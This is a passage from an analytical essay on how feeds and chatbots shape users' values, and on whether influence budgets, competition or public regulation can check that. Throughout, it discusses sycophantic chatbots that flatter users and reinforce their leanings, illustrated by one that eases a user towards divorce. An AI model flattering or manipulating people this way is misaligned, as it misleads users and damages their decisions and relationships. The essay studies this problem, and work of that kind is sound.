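One such judgement is the person's own view before the change. Franklin and colleagues stress meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. Tom could have told the chatbot at the start that he wanted to hear his wife's side. But relying on earlier judgements can lock people into their existing values, since the fourteen-year-old might well have vetoed the poetry lessons. Earlier judgements are therefore probably more useful about methods of influence than about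 outcomes, because people can refuse flattery in advance without knowing what they will come to value.

Moods and the effects of constant encouragement can fade during time away, so if Tom stops using the chatbot for two months and still thinks the same about his marriage, his opinion deserves more weight. But some effects outlast a break. Users of X who had begun to follow conservative accounts, for example, probably kept following them.

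People's judgements also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and every session repeated the same six comparisons. Depending on the comparison, people departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and they were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some had begun to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random.

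If people depart from their usual answer 15% of the time, two independent answers to the same question will differ about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 26%). A single changed answer after a break may therefore be noise, and asking several times would be better.

Independent advice can supply what the system left out. A friend or counsellor could ask Tom how his wife would describe the same two months. Another AI system might ask this too, but not if it had learned from similar approval ratings, because it would then be sycophantic as well and its agreement would add little. But advisers have their own values, and people tend to consult those who will agree with them.

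These checks have different weaknesses, so they provide better evidence together than separately. They can show that Tom's approval does not depend on his nightly conversations with the chatbot, though they cannot prove that a value is authentic.

### Constraints and an influence budget

Kanwal and Tran turn several of these ideas into constraints on an AI system that is trying to improve someone's well-being. They write the person's preferences at time t as θₜ, which covers all four of the layers of preference they distinguish. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they keep beliefs separate from θ.

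Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers:

Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh is high when the layers recommend incompatible actions in the situation sₜ. The factor γ can give less weight to distant conflict, and ε_coh is the total conflict that the designers will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a person who works to support a family but works so much that family life suffers. The constraint would discourage a system from making that conflict worse. But a system can also reduce conflict by weakening a value. Once Ruth no longer respects thrift, her wish for an expensive phone conflicts with nothing, so she may count as more coherent.

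Reflective endorsement limits the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, τ, as judged at the final time T:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available alternative. But the person judges from θ_T, the outlook that the system helped to produce, so the flattering chatbot could easily pass this test. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the person is asked, and they mention judging over a period of time instead.

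Bounded influence limits how far the system may move people, whatever they think of it afterwards, and so offers some protection against tainted reflection. It compares preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every step

Here d is a measure of distance, E stands for the expected preferences and B is the influence budget. To see how the budget works, suppose a simple model of Ruth scores her liking for bicycles and her respect for thrift from 0 to 1, and adds the two differences to get the distance:

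| Month | Baseline: bicycles, thrift | With the feed: bicycles, thrift | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.6 |

The total is 1.2, so the feed would pass with a budget of 1.5 and fail with a budget of 1. Because the sum counts the distance again each month, a lasting change keeps using up the budget even after Ruth stops changing.

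The formulas have two technical weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any one time, however slowly the person got there. The formulas also measure the distance between expected preferences, so if a feed were equally likely to push Ruth's politics left or right by the same amount, the two possibilities would cancel out and its measured influence would be zero.

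Any better formula would still depend on value judgements. The distance measure in the example gives a loss of 0.1 in respect for thrift the same weight as a gain of 0.1 in liking for bicycles. If the designers count thrift ten times as heavily, the distance in the third month becomes 1.5 and the total 2.1, so the feed now exceeds the budget of 1.5. They can justify the heavier weight only by claiming that thrift matters more than a taste in videos. Setting the budget also requires a judgement about how much influence is acceptable, and many people would want a year of school to change a child more than a year of advertisements does.

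Choosing the baseline is even harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education. For Ruth, the baseline could be a chronological feed, no feed or an evening of television. If television would have weakened her respect for thrift just as much, the feed's measured effect would be zero. The reply to Ammann favours the natural-shifts standard, which judges a system by the values people would have had without it. This standard should prevent the worst harms.

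However, a baseline of no intervention favours whatever is already happening. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences involve harms such as addiction, discrimination or violence. The baseline would also protect adaptive preferences. A system that left the housebound woman content without visitors would use none of its budget, but a system that helped her to want company again would use some.

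An influence budget, like the penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested on simulated feeds, ignores the direction of a change, so arguing a man out of a conspiracy theory could use as much of the budget as flattering Tom into leaving his wife. Kanwal and Tran's fourth constraint, epistemic integrity, can distinguish these cases. It requires that a system not be expected to increase the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. A chatbot that corrects the conspiracy theory meets this requirement, but one that gives Tom a false picture of his wife does not. The constraint does not apply to moral disagreement, so it cannot settle whether Ruth was right to value thrift. Under their fifth constraint, a system that is unsure what someone wants should favour actions that keep the person's options open. It could still introduce a pupil to poetry, but it should not hurry Tom into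 a divorce.

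## Whether satisfied users and competition are enough

Somebody has to set an influence budget, and defenders of markets would rather leave that decision to users. They argue that people choose products they like and leave when they notice a product manipulating them, so a company that treats its users badly loses them to one that treats them better. A café with bad coffee loses customers without any official having to define good coffee. On this view, no official has to decide whether thrift matters more than bicycles either, because Ruth decides for herself whenever she renews her chatbot subscription.

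### Whether users want to be flattered

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest some savings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions, they then talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

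Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

Even with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation, probably because it also told them things they had overlooked. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

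Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot. The two results may be compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared a typically agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with a more agreeable one. Users may like agreement up to roughly the level companies now supply, and dislike more than that. Or people may care more about being told they are right in a quarrel than in a decision about savings.

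If the explanation based on levels is correct, competition does restrain flattery, but only down to the level users like best. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues liked a level of flattery that made them less willing to apologise.

### Two feeds with satisfied users

Suppose feed A shows short, fast clips and feed B shows long documentaries. After a year, each feed's users have come to like what they see. Asked to score both feeds out of ten, they answer:

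| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| People formed by feed A | 8 | 5 |
| People formed by feed B | 3 | 7 |

Each feed's users are satisfied with it, and nobody wants to switch. A reviewer who checked only user satisfaction would have approved whichever feed the town happened to get. That reasoning is circular, because each feed helped to shape the preferences its users judge it by. The problem arises even if neither taste is bad.

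One could try to break the tie by noting that A's users are happier with their feed than B's users are with theirs, by 8 to 7. But a point may not mean the same to both groups, and feed A may have made its users more generous judges. Averaging over everybody gives no stable answer either. If p is the share of people formed by feed A, the average scores are

feed A: 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p

feed B: 5p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 2p

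With equal numbers, B wins by 6 to 5.5. But A wins once it has formed more than four-sevenths of the population, or about 57%. The company behind A could therefore win by reaching more people first, without improving the feed.

People who have used neither feed would be free of this influence, but they know the least about living with either one. Those who have spent a year with each would know more, though their answers might depend on which they used first.

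Satisfaction is still useful evidence. If feed C's users rated it 4 and rated feed B 6, feed C would fail by standards it had helped form, which is strong evidence against it. Researchers could also compare A and B on something both groups care about, such as sleep. But they couldn't rank two feeds by satisfaction alone if each had shaped its users to like it.

### Individual choice without fixed preferences

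Some economists accept that preferences change and still want individual choices to decide. In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) asks whether people have the opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. He does not assume that these preferences are coherent. In his model, traders who compete for profit provide such opportunities even to consumers whose choices are inconsistent.

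This criterion avoids the circularity because it does not rank the two feeds and requires only that everyone can get either of them. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden describes a "responsible agent" who regards her future preferences as her own, even if they are not what she would now like them to be. Ruth in December would therefore have no complaint on behalf of Ruth in January. Changing what users want would not make an AI company fail Sugden's test, but making accounts hard to close would, as would stopping users from taking their chat history to a rival they preferred.

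Sugden concedes that markets do not reliably satisfy people who want to restrict their future choices. If one firm sells Ruth a lock for her video app, another can sell her a way around it. He accepts that some people would choose enforced limits on addictive products, but considers such cases exceptional. They may be more common with phones, since many people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment chose to limit their own use. But the limit-setting tool was voluntary, so a market could supply something like it.

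Viktor Vanberg belongs to the ordoliberal tradition, a German school of thought that relies on legal rules to keep markets competitive and prevent concentrations of power. He also takes people's actual choices as the standard, provided they are voluntary and informed. A chatbot that hid paid recommendations would fail this standard, and the main remedy would be to tell users the facts.

An experiment on end-of-life care suggests that informing people may not be enough to undo a default's influence on their choices. In 2013, Halpern and colleagues gave patients with terminal illnesses a form on which to choose between care focused on comfort and treatment to extend life. When the comfort option was already ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 66% when neither option was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random and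 let patients change their choices, but only two of 132 did. Some patients may have had no firm preference and been content with either option. Even so, a choice can be voluntary and informed and still depend heavily on who designed the form.

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, another economist in this tradition, pays more attention to how preferences form. People influence one another constantly, so in his view a preference can count as a measure of someone's welfare if the influences on that person competed and no one had a monopoly. Ruth hears from her sister, her colleagues and two companies, so her preferences would probably count. Tom's might not, because he heard opinions about his marriage only from a chatbot. Having several rival chatbots would not help him much if they had all learned to agree with him.

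Von Weizsäcker also offers a way to rank outcomes when preferences change. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he considers improvement sequences, chains of changes that people prefer at each step. He argues that welfare economics remains possible if and only if preferences are "adaptive", meaning broadly that people come to favour what they are used to, whether or not their options were restricted. Under some technical conditions, improvement sequences then never lead back to where they started, so a state that people can reach through one counts as better than the starting point.

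In the two-feed example, nobody would switch directly. But suppose feed A adds a few documentaries, and its users like the mixture better. After a year of this, they might prefer feed B to the mixture. If no similar path led from B back to A, this theory would rank B higher. If people tired of whatever they had and kept switching back and forth, the theory could not rank the feeds, because each switch would count as an improvement even though people ended up where they started. An app that keeps users moving from one craze to the next might have this effect.

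The theory would forbid a company from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist in one step, since he would refuse. But it might allow the company to get him there through many small steps, each of which he liked at the time.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes the opportunities people have from their control over the process of choosing, which includes being able to question the norms they have absorbed. Autoplay can fail to give viewers that control even on a service with thousands of videos, because it leaves them no pause to decide. More competition does not automatically give people the ability to question their own wants, so schools or friends may have to.

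Sugden, Vanberg and von Weizsäcker would probably all accept a feed that gradually weakens its users' respect for thrift, if it is honest, has many rivals and is easy to delete. They could defend this by saying that people are entitled to change their minds. Their proposals protect the conditions of choice, which matter a great deal, but provide no way to judge whether a change in values was good.

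### When competition corrects harm

If a kettle leaks, buyers find out within a day, warn others and choose another brand. Buyers react more slowly when quality is hard to judge, as with medical advice, or when the damage is gradual, as with lead in paint. A feed or chatbot can have both problems. A user might sleep badly or see less of their friends for a year without connecting either to the app.

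A simple condition shows what competition needs. Let c be the enjoyment that users give up now by choosing a safer product, h the later harm it spares them, and q the share of that harm which they notice and attribute to the product. They will choose the safer product if

q × h > c

If the safer feed gives users £1 less enjoyment a month but spares them £3 worth of harm, they will prefer it only if they recognise more than a third of that harm. If they recognise only a fifth, they value the benefit at 60p and stay with the harmful feed, so a company that switched to the safer design would lose customers.

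When the harm is a change in the user's values, q can be close to zero however long the user waits. Ruth will eventually notice that she is sleeping poorly, but if she loses her respect for thrift, she will not miss it.

Competition also requires that users have an alternative to switch to. A person who dislikes one toaster can buy another that does the same job, but nobody can get the same social network with different software choosing the posts. Where advertisers pay for the service, a user's unhappiness costs the company little until the user spends less time there.

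### A product people would rather nobody had

People may also use a product because others do. To study this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025). A random draw of the payment gave students a reason to answer honestly, since overstating the amount could only make them miss an offer they wanted.

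The students valued three situations. In one, they alone would deactivate their account. In another, they would do so after the researchers had also offered other students at their university money to deactivate. Finally, they valued an arrangement under which all participating students, including themselves, would deactivate together. The average user's answers were:

| Value to current users of keeping the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
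|---|---|---|
| Others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| Others also receive an offer to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part deactivates together | −$24 | −$6 |

According to the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users gave the platform's existence a negative value, meaning they would pay to have everyone leave it. Among students who did not use the platforms, 83% would pay to have TikTok switched off on campus, and 56% would pay for the same with Instagram.

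These answers are consistent if being left out is unpleasant. If the average user's well-being is set at 0 when nobody on campus has TikTok, using it along with everybody else is worth −$24. Since the user would need $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, being the only one without it must be worth −24 − 55 = −$79. So it makes sense to stay on TikTok and also to wish that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and note that it can affect fully rational people with good self-control. It shows that heavy use is poor evidence of benefit, even if the platform hasn't changed anyone's preferences.

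One limitation of the experiment is that the researchers promised to carry out the joint deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, which suggests that doubt did not cause the result.

When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 60% in the payment experiment. The direct figure for Instagram was higher, at 57%. The trap's existence therefore seems better established than its size. For map apps, the direct figure was 5%, and students valued the apps' existence positively, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain the results. Some students may, however, disapprove of how their classmates use TikTok. College students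 may also fear missing out more than older adults do.

Competition can make such a trap worse. A company can increase demand by improving its product, but also by making life harder for people who don't use it. The policy brief gives the example of TikTok, which stops people without an account from reading the comments on videos. A better rival doesn't free a student whose friends all stay on the old platform, and Bursztyn and colleagues aren't sure that splitting the market among more platforms would help. A chatbot that people use alone probably creates less of a trap, because people lose little by not joining when their friends do.

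The students' difficulty is coordination, so a business could try to sell them a way to leave together. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that works with retailers and other firms to organise shared breaks from social media. They therefore have a commercial interest in the finding. They say it is an open question whether many people will take up such offers.

### Subscriptions, audits and a choice of ranking

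A feed that carries advertisements earns more if Ruth watches for four hours instead of one, while a subscription service earns the same as long as she renews. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to maximise her time, but the company still has an incentive to form a habit that makes cancelling unpleasant, or to flatter her just before the renewal date. Subscription services can also have their own biases. In a theoretical model by Marc Bourreau and Germain Gaudin, a streaming platform steers subscribers towards the songs or films that cost it least to supply.

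Independent audits could raise q in the condition above by finding harms that users overlook. An auditor could measure how a feed affects sleep, or how often a chatbot invents facts, and publish the results. But users would have to understand the audits and decide which auditors to trust, even if auditors checked one another. An auditor whose income depends on the companies has a reason to be lenient. Standard tests can also miss harm to a small group, as Williams and colleagues found. And even if an audit found that respect for thrift had fallen among a feed's users, those who had stopped caring about thrift would have no reason to leave.

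A more ambitious remedy would separate the ranking from the platform, so that Ruth could keep her contacts and choose whose software sorted their posts. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feeds. A large platform would have to share data with rivals, which it has little reason to do voluntarily. Some people worry that more options would overwhelm users. A well-known experiment found that shoppers were less likely to buy jam when a stall offered 24 kinds instead of six, but Sugden points out that later research did not replicate the result.

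*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people can tell a good ranking from a bad one. The 284 American participants first revealed how much risk they liked. They then chose repeatedly from ranked lists of lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm put the lotteries that best suited the participant at the top. The other also favoured lotteries that cost the imaginary platform less to pay out. Participants knew only that "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" differed, and they tried each for ten rounds.

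The biased algorithm lowered the average value of the lotteries people chose by $0.70, from about $6. People adapted to some extent, taking the top lottery 21% of the time under the biased algorithm and 45% of the time under the one that served them. But they spent about 18 seconds on each choice with either algorithm, so the better ranking saved them no time.

Participants then received $1, which they could spend on raising their chance of getting a particular algorithm for the last ten rounds, at two cents per percentage point above 50%. On average they spent $0.14 in favour of the better algorithm, which raised its chance to 57%. How much participants paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from the better algorithm. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, but that platforms might be able to sell better rankings.

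The pricing makes the result harder to interpret. Paying $1 for certainty raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by only 50 percentage points, so it was worthwhile only if that algorithm was worth over $2 more than the other. The difference was smaller than that for every attitude to risk, and people who wanted as much money as possible should have paid nothing. The experiment shows that people priced the algorithms badly, but not that they would choose badly if switching were free. Letting people choose for free would better test what Bluesky offers.

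The lotteries also had known odds, and twenty minutes was too short for the algorithms to change how much risk people liked. Ordinary feeds differ in both respects. If users in the two-feed example could freely choose their ranking, nobody would switch, because each group prefers the feed that shaped its preferences.

### Which failures competition can correct

Competition corrects a failure when users notice it, dislike it and can escape it one at a time. Companion chatbots and video apps present cases that differ on all three points:

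| Failure | Do users object? | Can one user escape alone? | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy flattery or dull videos | Yes, quickly | Usually | Corrects it |
| Pleasant agreement that damages friendships | Seldom | Yes | Keeps it at the level users like |
| Poor sleep or lost friendships after years of use | Late, if they find the cause | Yes, though habit makes it hard | Corrects it slowly, and faster with good audits |
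| Use driven by fear of missing out | Often | Only at a high cost | Leaves it in place or makes it worse |
| A change in values that the user now approves of | No | They do not want to | None |

Clumsy flattery and dull videos probably account for most everyday complaints about these products, and the case for leaving those problems to the market is strong. Subscriptions and a choice of ranking would strengthen it by making wasted time less profitable for companies and making it easier for users to leave. People caught in a trap, however, can get out only through coordination, whether a company, a university or a government organises it.

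Unlike the other cases, a change in values that the user approves of may not be a failure. We can't tell from Ruth's renewed subscription whether she is happier or worse off without her respect for thrift. If she is happier, competition has nothing to correct.

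## Whether the public may govern influences on what people want

Where competition fails to correct a harm, it doesn't follow that a legislature would do better. Someone who wants public bodies to step in has to defend four premises:

1. Feeds, chatbots and similar technologies shape some of what people want and value.
2. Some of this shaping serves the company at the expense of the user or the public.
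3. Markets do not reliably correct it.
4. Public bodies have the standing and the competence to correct it.

If all four premises are true, the public may govern such influence. The evidence for the first premise is stronger for time spent and political opinions than for lasting values. The second premise is supported mainly by what training rewards and by short experiments. The third applies to harms that users do not notice or cannot escape alone.

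The fourth premise makes one claim about standing, the right to decide for other people, and another about competence, the ability to decide well. A neighbour who knows more about nutrition than Ruth still has no standing to plan her meals. A parliament may have standing to regulate chatbots even if none of its members understand how developers train them.

### Why the law cannot leave preferences alone

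In writings from 1986 to 1993, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the public has standing to govern influences on what people want. He argued in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (1993) that government sometimes cannot find out what people want and help them get it, as his opponents thought it should, because what people want depends on what the law has already given them.

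He started from a result by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a railway's smoke harms nearby farms, bargaining costs nothing, and the farmers value clean air more than the railway values emitting smoke. If the railway has the right to emit smoke, the farmers will pay it to stop. If the farmers have the right to clean air, the railway will not offer enough to buy that right from them. The air ends up clean whichever side the law initially gives the right to.

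This assumes that the farmers value clean air equally in both cases. Many studies have found that people value a thing more once they have it, which is called the endowment effect. In one survey, hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to prevent the destruction of a duck habitat, but would demand at least $1,044 to accept it. Suppose a developer would gain $600 per hunter by draining the marsh. If the developer has the right to drain it, the marsh will be drained, because the hunters would pay only $247 each to save it. It will be preserved if the hunters have the right to keep it, because $600 each is too little to buy them out. An official who asks which outcome people prefer will therefore get an answer that depends on who holds the right.

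Surveys are a poor guide to behaviour, but experiments show similar effects. Researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and let a third group choose, of whom 56% took the chocolate. Yet only 11% of those given a mug swapped it for chocolate, and only 10% of those given chocolate swapped it for a mug.

Government also cannot avoid the problem by staying out. A state that lets the railway pollute also stops the farmers from blocking the track, so it has granted the railway a right and enforces it. Likewise, if no statute mentions how feeds are ranked, ordinary property and contract law leaves ranking to the company. Ruth may dislike this arrangement, or she may never have thought she could have a right over ranking.

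Sunstein admits that some explanations of the endowment effect involve no change in preferences. People may ask a high price out of bargaining habit or fear of regretting a trade. In some studies, the gap between selling and buying prices shrinks as people gain trading experience. He also concedes that on most particular issues the law has little effect on the relevant preferences, so officials can take them as given. His argument shows that a legal system cannot be neutral overall, but it doesn't justify any particular intervention, so someone who proposes a rule on autoplay still has to show that autoplay does harm.

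In *Democracy and Shifting Preferences* (1993), Sunstein named three kinds of case in which the public may override what people choose as consumers:

- **Collective judgments.** People may want things as citizens that they do not choose as consumers. Someone who seldom recycles may vote to make recycling compulsory, because one household's effort achieves little unless others join in. The students who used TikTok but would have paid to remove it from campus were in a similar position.
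- **Preferences that have adapted to unjust or limited options.** People who have never known clean air may not ask for it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, those who lived closest gave the lowest estimates of the danger, though Sunstein notes that they may have been better informed.
- **Choices that harm the chooser over time.** Each cigarette may seem worth smoking, while the habit as a whole makes the smoker's life worse by the smoker's own standards.

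In a reply to Sunstein, *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* (Ferejohn, 1993) describes a sceptical position it calls Burkean, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. A Burkean accepts that institutions shape preferences but doubts that officials can predict the effects of changing them, or would choose well if they could. Ferejohn points out that the same doubt applies to markets and customs, which nobody designed to produce good preferences. Deciding whether to intervene therefore requires a theory that predicts the results.

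Regulators of feeds and chatbots are least competent where the stakes may be highest. They can estimate how a design affects the time people spend on it, but no one can yet predict how it will affect a commitment such as thrift. Status quo bias adds to the difficulty. Sunstein observes that governments regulate new risks more strictly than equal old ones, sometimes with perverse results. For example, new cars must meet tougher pollution standards than old ones, which gives people a reason to keep dirty old cars running. A regulator might similarly restrict companion chatbots while ignoring television programmes that do as much harm.

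### Neutrality and paternalism

Many liberals hold that the state should not favour one way of life over another. On their view, no official should use the law to make Ruth more frugal or more extravagant. Sunstein replies that every set of legal rules pushes people in some direction. Laws do have such effects, but liberals can answer that they care about the reasons for a law. A law requiring apps to disclose how they rank videos might make Ruth more or less thrifty, but a legislator could support it without having a view on thrift. The legislator could hardly defend a subsidy for videos in praise of saving without thinking that thrift is good.

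Sunstein's argument does not defeat this version of neutrality, which still permits rules against deception and rules that make it easier to leave a service. It also permits some action on TikTok, because students who would pay to be rid of the app are expressing their own preference. But a ban would also apply to the minority who value it. A campus could instead help students who want to leave do so together.

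The paternalism objection is that Ruth is an adult and is entitled to spend her evenings on bicycle videos if she wants to, even if she would be happier asleep. The best reply is that some measures help people do what they have already decided to do. Many participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment limited their own phone use when they had a tool for it. A law could require every phone to include such a tool without forcing anyone to use it.

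Sunstein also argues, more boldly, that people may come to like what the law requires. Recycling is a nuisance at first, but once it becomes a habit, people may mind it less or even take satisfaction in it, much as someone who dislikes brushing their teeth feels worse when they skip it. He adds that government should first be certain that the long-term effects are good.

Without that condition, the reply would excuse a great deal, since a company could equally say that its users came to like the feed. If Tom's approval of his divorce is weak evidence that the chatbot treated him well, a citizen's later approval of a compulsory habit is also weak evidence for the law that formed it. Compulsory recycling has a better justification because rubbish harms other people, but a law meant only to improve the character of those who obey it lacks that justification.

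### Speech, thought and political capture

Feeds and chatbots both deliver speech. A platform can argue that ranking posts is an editorial choice, and a user who asks a chatbot about ambulance times has a strong interest in getting an answer that no official has edited. Regulating influence on values also carries a particular danger, because speech is often meant to change what people care about. A law that penalised speakers whenever their listeners' values changed would apply to any sermon or campaign speech that changed its audience's values.

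Defenders of regulation can accept this and support rules on the method of influence. A rule against hidden advertisements applies whatever the product, and a rule on autoplay applies to videos of sermons and football alike. Limits on what a company may reward in training are harder to classify, because they affect which answers the chatbot gives. Such a limit is easier to defend if it mentions no viewpoint and leaves the company free to publish what it likes.

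Freedom of thought is a reason both for and against governing these influences. Users have an interest in forming their own views without covert manipulation by a company. But enforcing an influence budget would require records of what people value and how that changes, and a government that held those records would be more dangerous than most feeds. Regulators could reduce this risk by testing products on paid volunteers, as researchers already do, instead of monitoring the public.

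The fear of capture is that those in power will use the rules for their own ends, but industries can do this too. An American clean-air programme stops states that met national standards in 1977 from letting their air get worse, even if it would remain very clean. Representatives of states with dirty air were disproportionately in favour, and Sunstein has no doubt that they wanted to stop polluting employers from moving away. He thinks the public's attachment to the status quo also helped the programme. He warns that it is generally hard to distinguish a law that came from public deliberation from one that served an organised group and was only presented as the result of deliberation.

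Governments that want to shape opinion have begun to direct AI. Chinese rules introduced in August 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and the order described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. The Chinese rules reach much further because they apply to what the public can use, while the American order covered government purchases. But the American order could also affect the public, because a developer that sells one model to everyone has a reason to satisfy its largest customer. In both cases, those in power decided which values were acceptable.

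A democracy could misuse powers to govern influences on what people want. But officials can put pressure on companies even without a statute, through contracts, private calls and threats of investigation. A published rule that courts can review at least lets opponents see what the government has demanded. This favours narrow powers with open procedures and counts heavily against giving any ministry a general power to correct the public's values.

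### Voters shaped by the systems they vote on

Sunstein holds that preferences cannot justify a rule that produced them. This is why Ruth's clicks are poor evidence in favor of the feed that shaped her clicking habits. But the person the feed has influenced also votes, so the argument that weakens consumer sovereignty seems to weaken democratic authority too.

Suppose the town with two feeds votes on which one to license. Each feed's users will vote for it, so the licence will go to whichever feed reached more than half of the voters first, and the vote is as circular as the satisfaction survey. Officials are no better placed to decide, since a minister may scroll through the same feed as Ruth, and an adviser may draft the bill with the chatbot it is meant to regulate. In the experiment on X, people who switched the algorithm on came to rank policy priorities differently, which gives this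 worry some support.

One reply is that votes and clicks serve different purposes. Companies cite clicks as evidence that a feed is good for its users, but clicks lose their value as evidence if the feed produced them. A vote is also a way to settle a dispute, and it can do that fairly even if none of the voters formed their opinions independently. People who grew up in a Catholic town may vote as Catholics, and few people think their votes should count for less.

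This reply defends the authority of elections, but it supports markets just as well. Sugden also treats choice as a right, whatever the origin of a person's preferences. A vote needs more justification than a purchase because it binds those who lost. Since defenders of regulation cannot claim that people are wise as voters but manipulated as consumers, they can only claim that some problems require a joint decision, and that voting is a fairer way to make one than letting a company decide.

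They can add that refusing to decide isn't neutral either. If a legislature declines to act because feeds have influenced its voters, the companies that run those feeds keep control over ranking. This is a good answer to someone who would disqualify the public altogether, but it doesn't show that a particular majority has judged well. For that, the public needs ways of deciding that depend less on the disputed influence, and three are worth testing.

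**Reversible rules.** A later parliament can repeal a mistaken law, but by then the law may have changed the preferences of the people reviewing it. In the mug experiment, everyone was free to swap, but about nine in ten kept what the researchers had happened to give them. A law that expires unless parliament renews it is somewhat better, because its supporters have to make their case again. It would help more if the law also required evidence from places or groups it had not covered, because it could not have shaped their views.

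**Plural institutions.** A proposal that must pass a legislature, a court and an independent regulator has to survive three separate judgments. Suppose each body has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a bad rule. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the same feeds and chatbots have swayed all three at once. The chance of a mistake then rises to

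0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107, or about 11%

Most of the protection is gone, even though the number of institutions is the same. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that institutions differ in what their members read and whom they answer to. A court that applies a principle from 1950 may be out of date, but recent feeds could not have shaped that principle.

Choosing the members of a decision-making assembly by lot makes it harder for a company or party to pack it, but does not remove an influence that has already reached the whole population. If feeds have led 60% of the public to hold a view, a random assembly of 150 people will usually start with between 52% and 68% who hold it, so any improvement must come from what the members do once they meet.

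How much citizens' assemblies can achieve depends on what politics is for. Elster (1986) contrasts two views: that politics is a compromise between given interests, decided by secret vote, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that it should aim at rational agreement through public debate. On the first view, an assembly is only a small, expensive opinion poll, while on the second it lets people question their views in front of others who do not share them. An assembly can also give its members several weekends of evidence and argument that no ranking algorithm selected. But its organisers choose the agenda and the witnesses, and a member who checks the evidence with a sycophantic chatbot each night is again exposed to AI influence. A few dozen people also have no mandate to bind millions, so they are better suited to proposing and reviewing rules than to making them.

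Together, these methods reduce the circularity but cannot eliminate it, so the public has a stronger claim to make some rules than others. A rule that lets independent researchers compare feeds would help people on every side make better decisions later. The claim is weaker for a rule that builds one generation's values into every chatbot, because it would shape the people who might later want to change it.

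### Governing conditions without prescribing values

That difference suggests a limit on what public bodies should do. They govern the conditions under which people form values when they regulate how influence works, for instance whether users know about it, can refuse it and can hear other views. They prescribe values when they decide which ones people should end up with. Some rules fall clearly on one side of this line, but others do not:

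| Rule | What it governs | What officials must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users which actions raise an item's score | Conditions | Which facts users need |
| Let users reset their viewing history | Conditions | How easy this has to be |
| Supply video apps with autoplay off | Conditions | That stopping is a better default than continuing |
| Bar companies from training feeds to maximise children's viewing time | Mostly conditions | Who counts as a child, and what is good for one |
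| Rank respectful posts above insulting ones | Partly values | What counts as respectful |
| Show people more videos that praise thrift | Values | That thrift is good |

The case for leaving values to individuals is weakest for children, because it rests mainly on people's ability to judge for themselves, and a seven-year-old mostly cannot. Somebody has to teach children to be honest before they can agree to it. Liberal societies divide this task among parents, schools and others so that none of them controls it completely. The state can prevent a company from encouraging a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot without taking over the child's upbringing. Giving parents full control would not be neutral either, since a gay teenager in a hostile home may need a source of advice that the parents would block.

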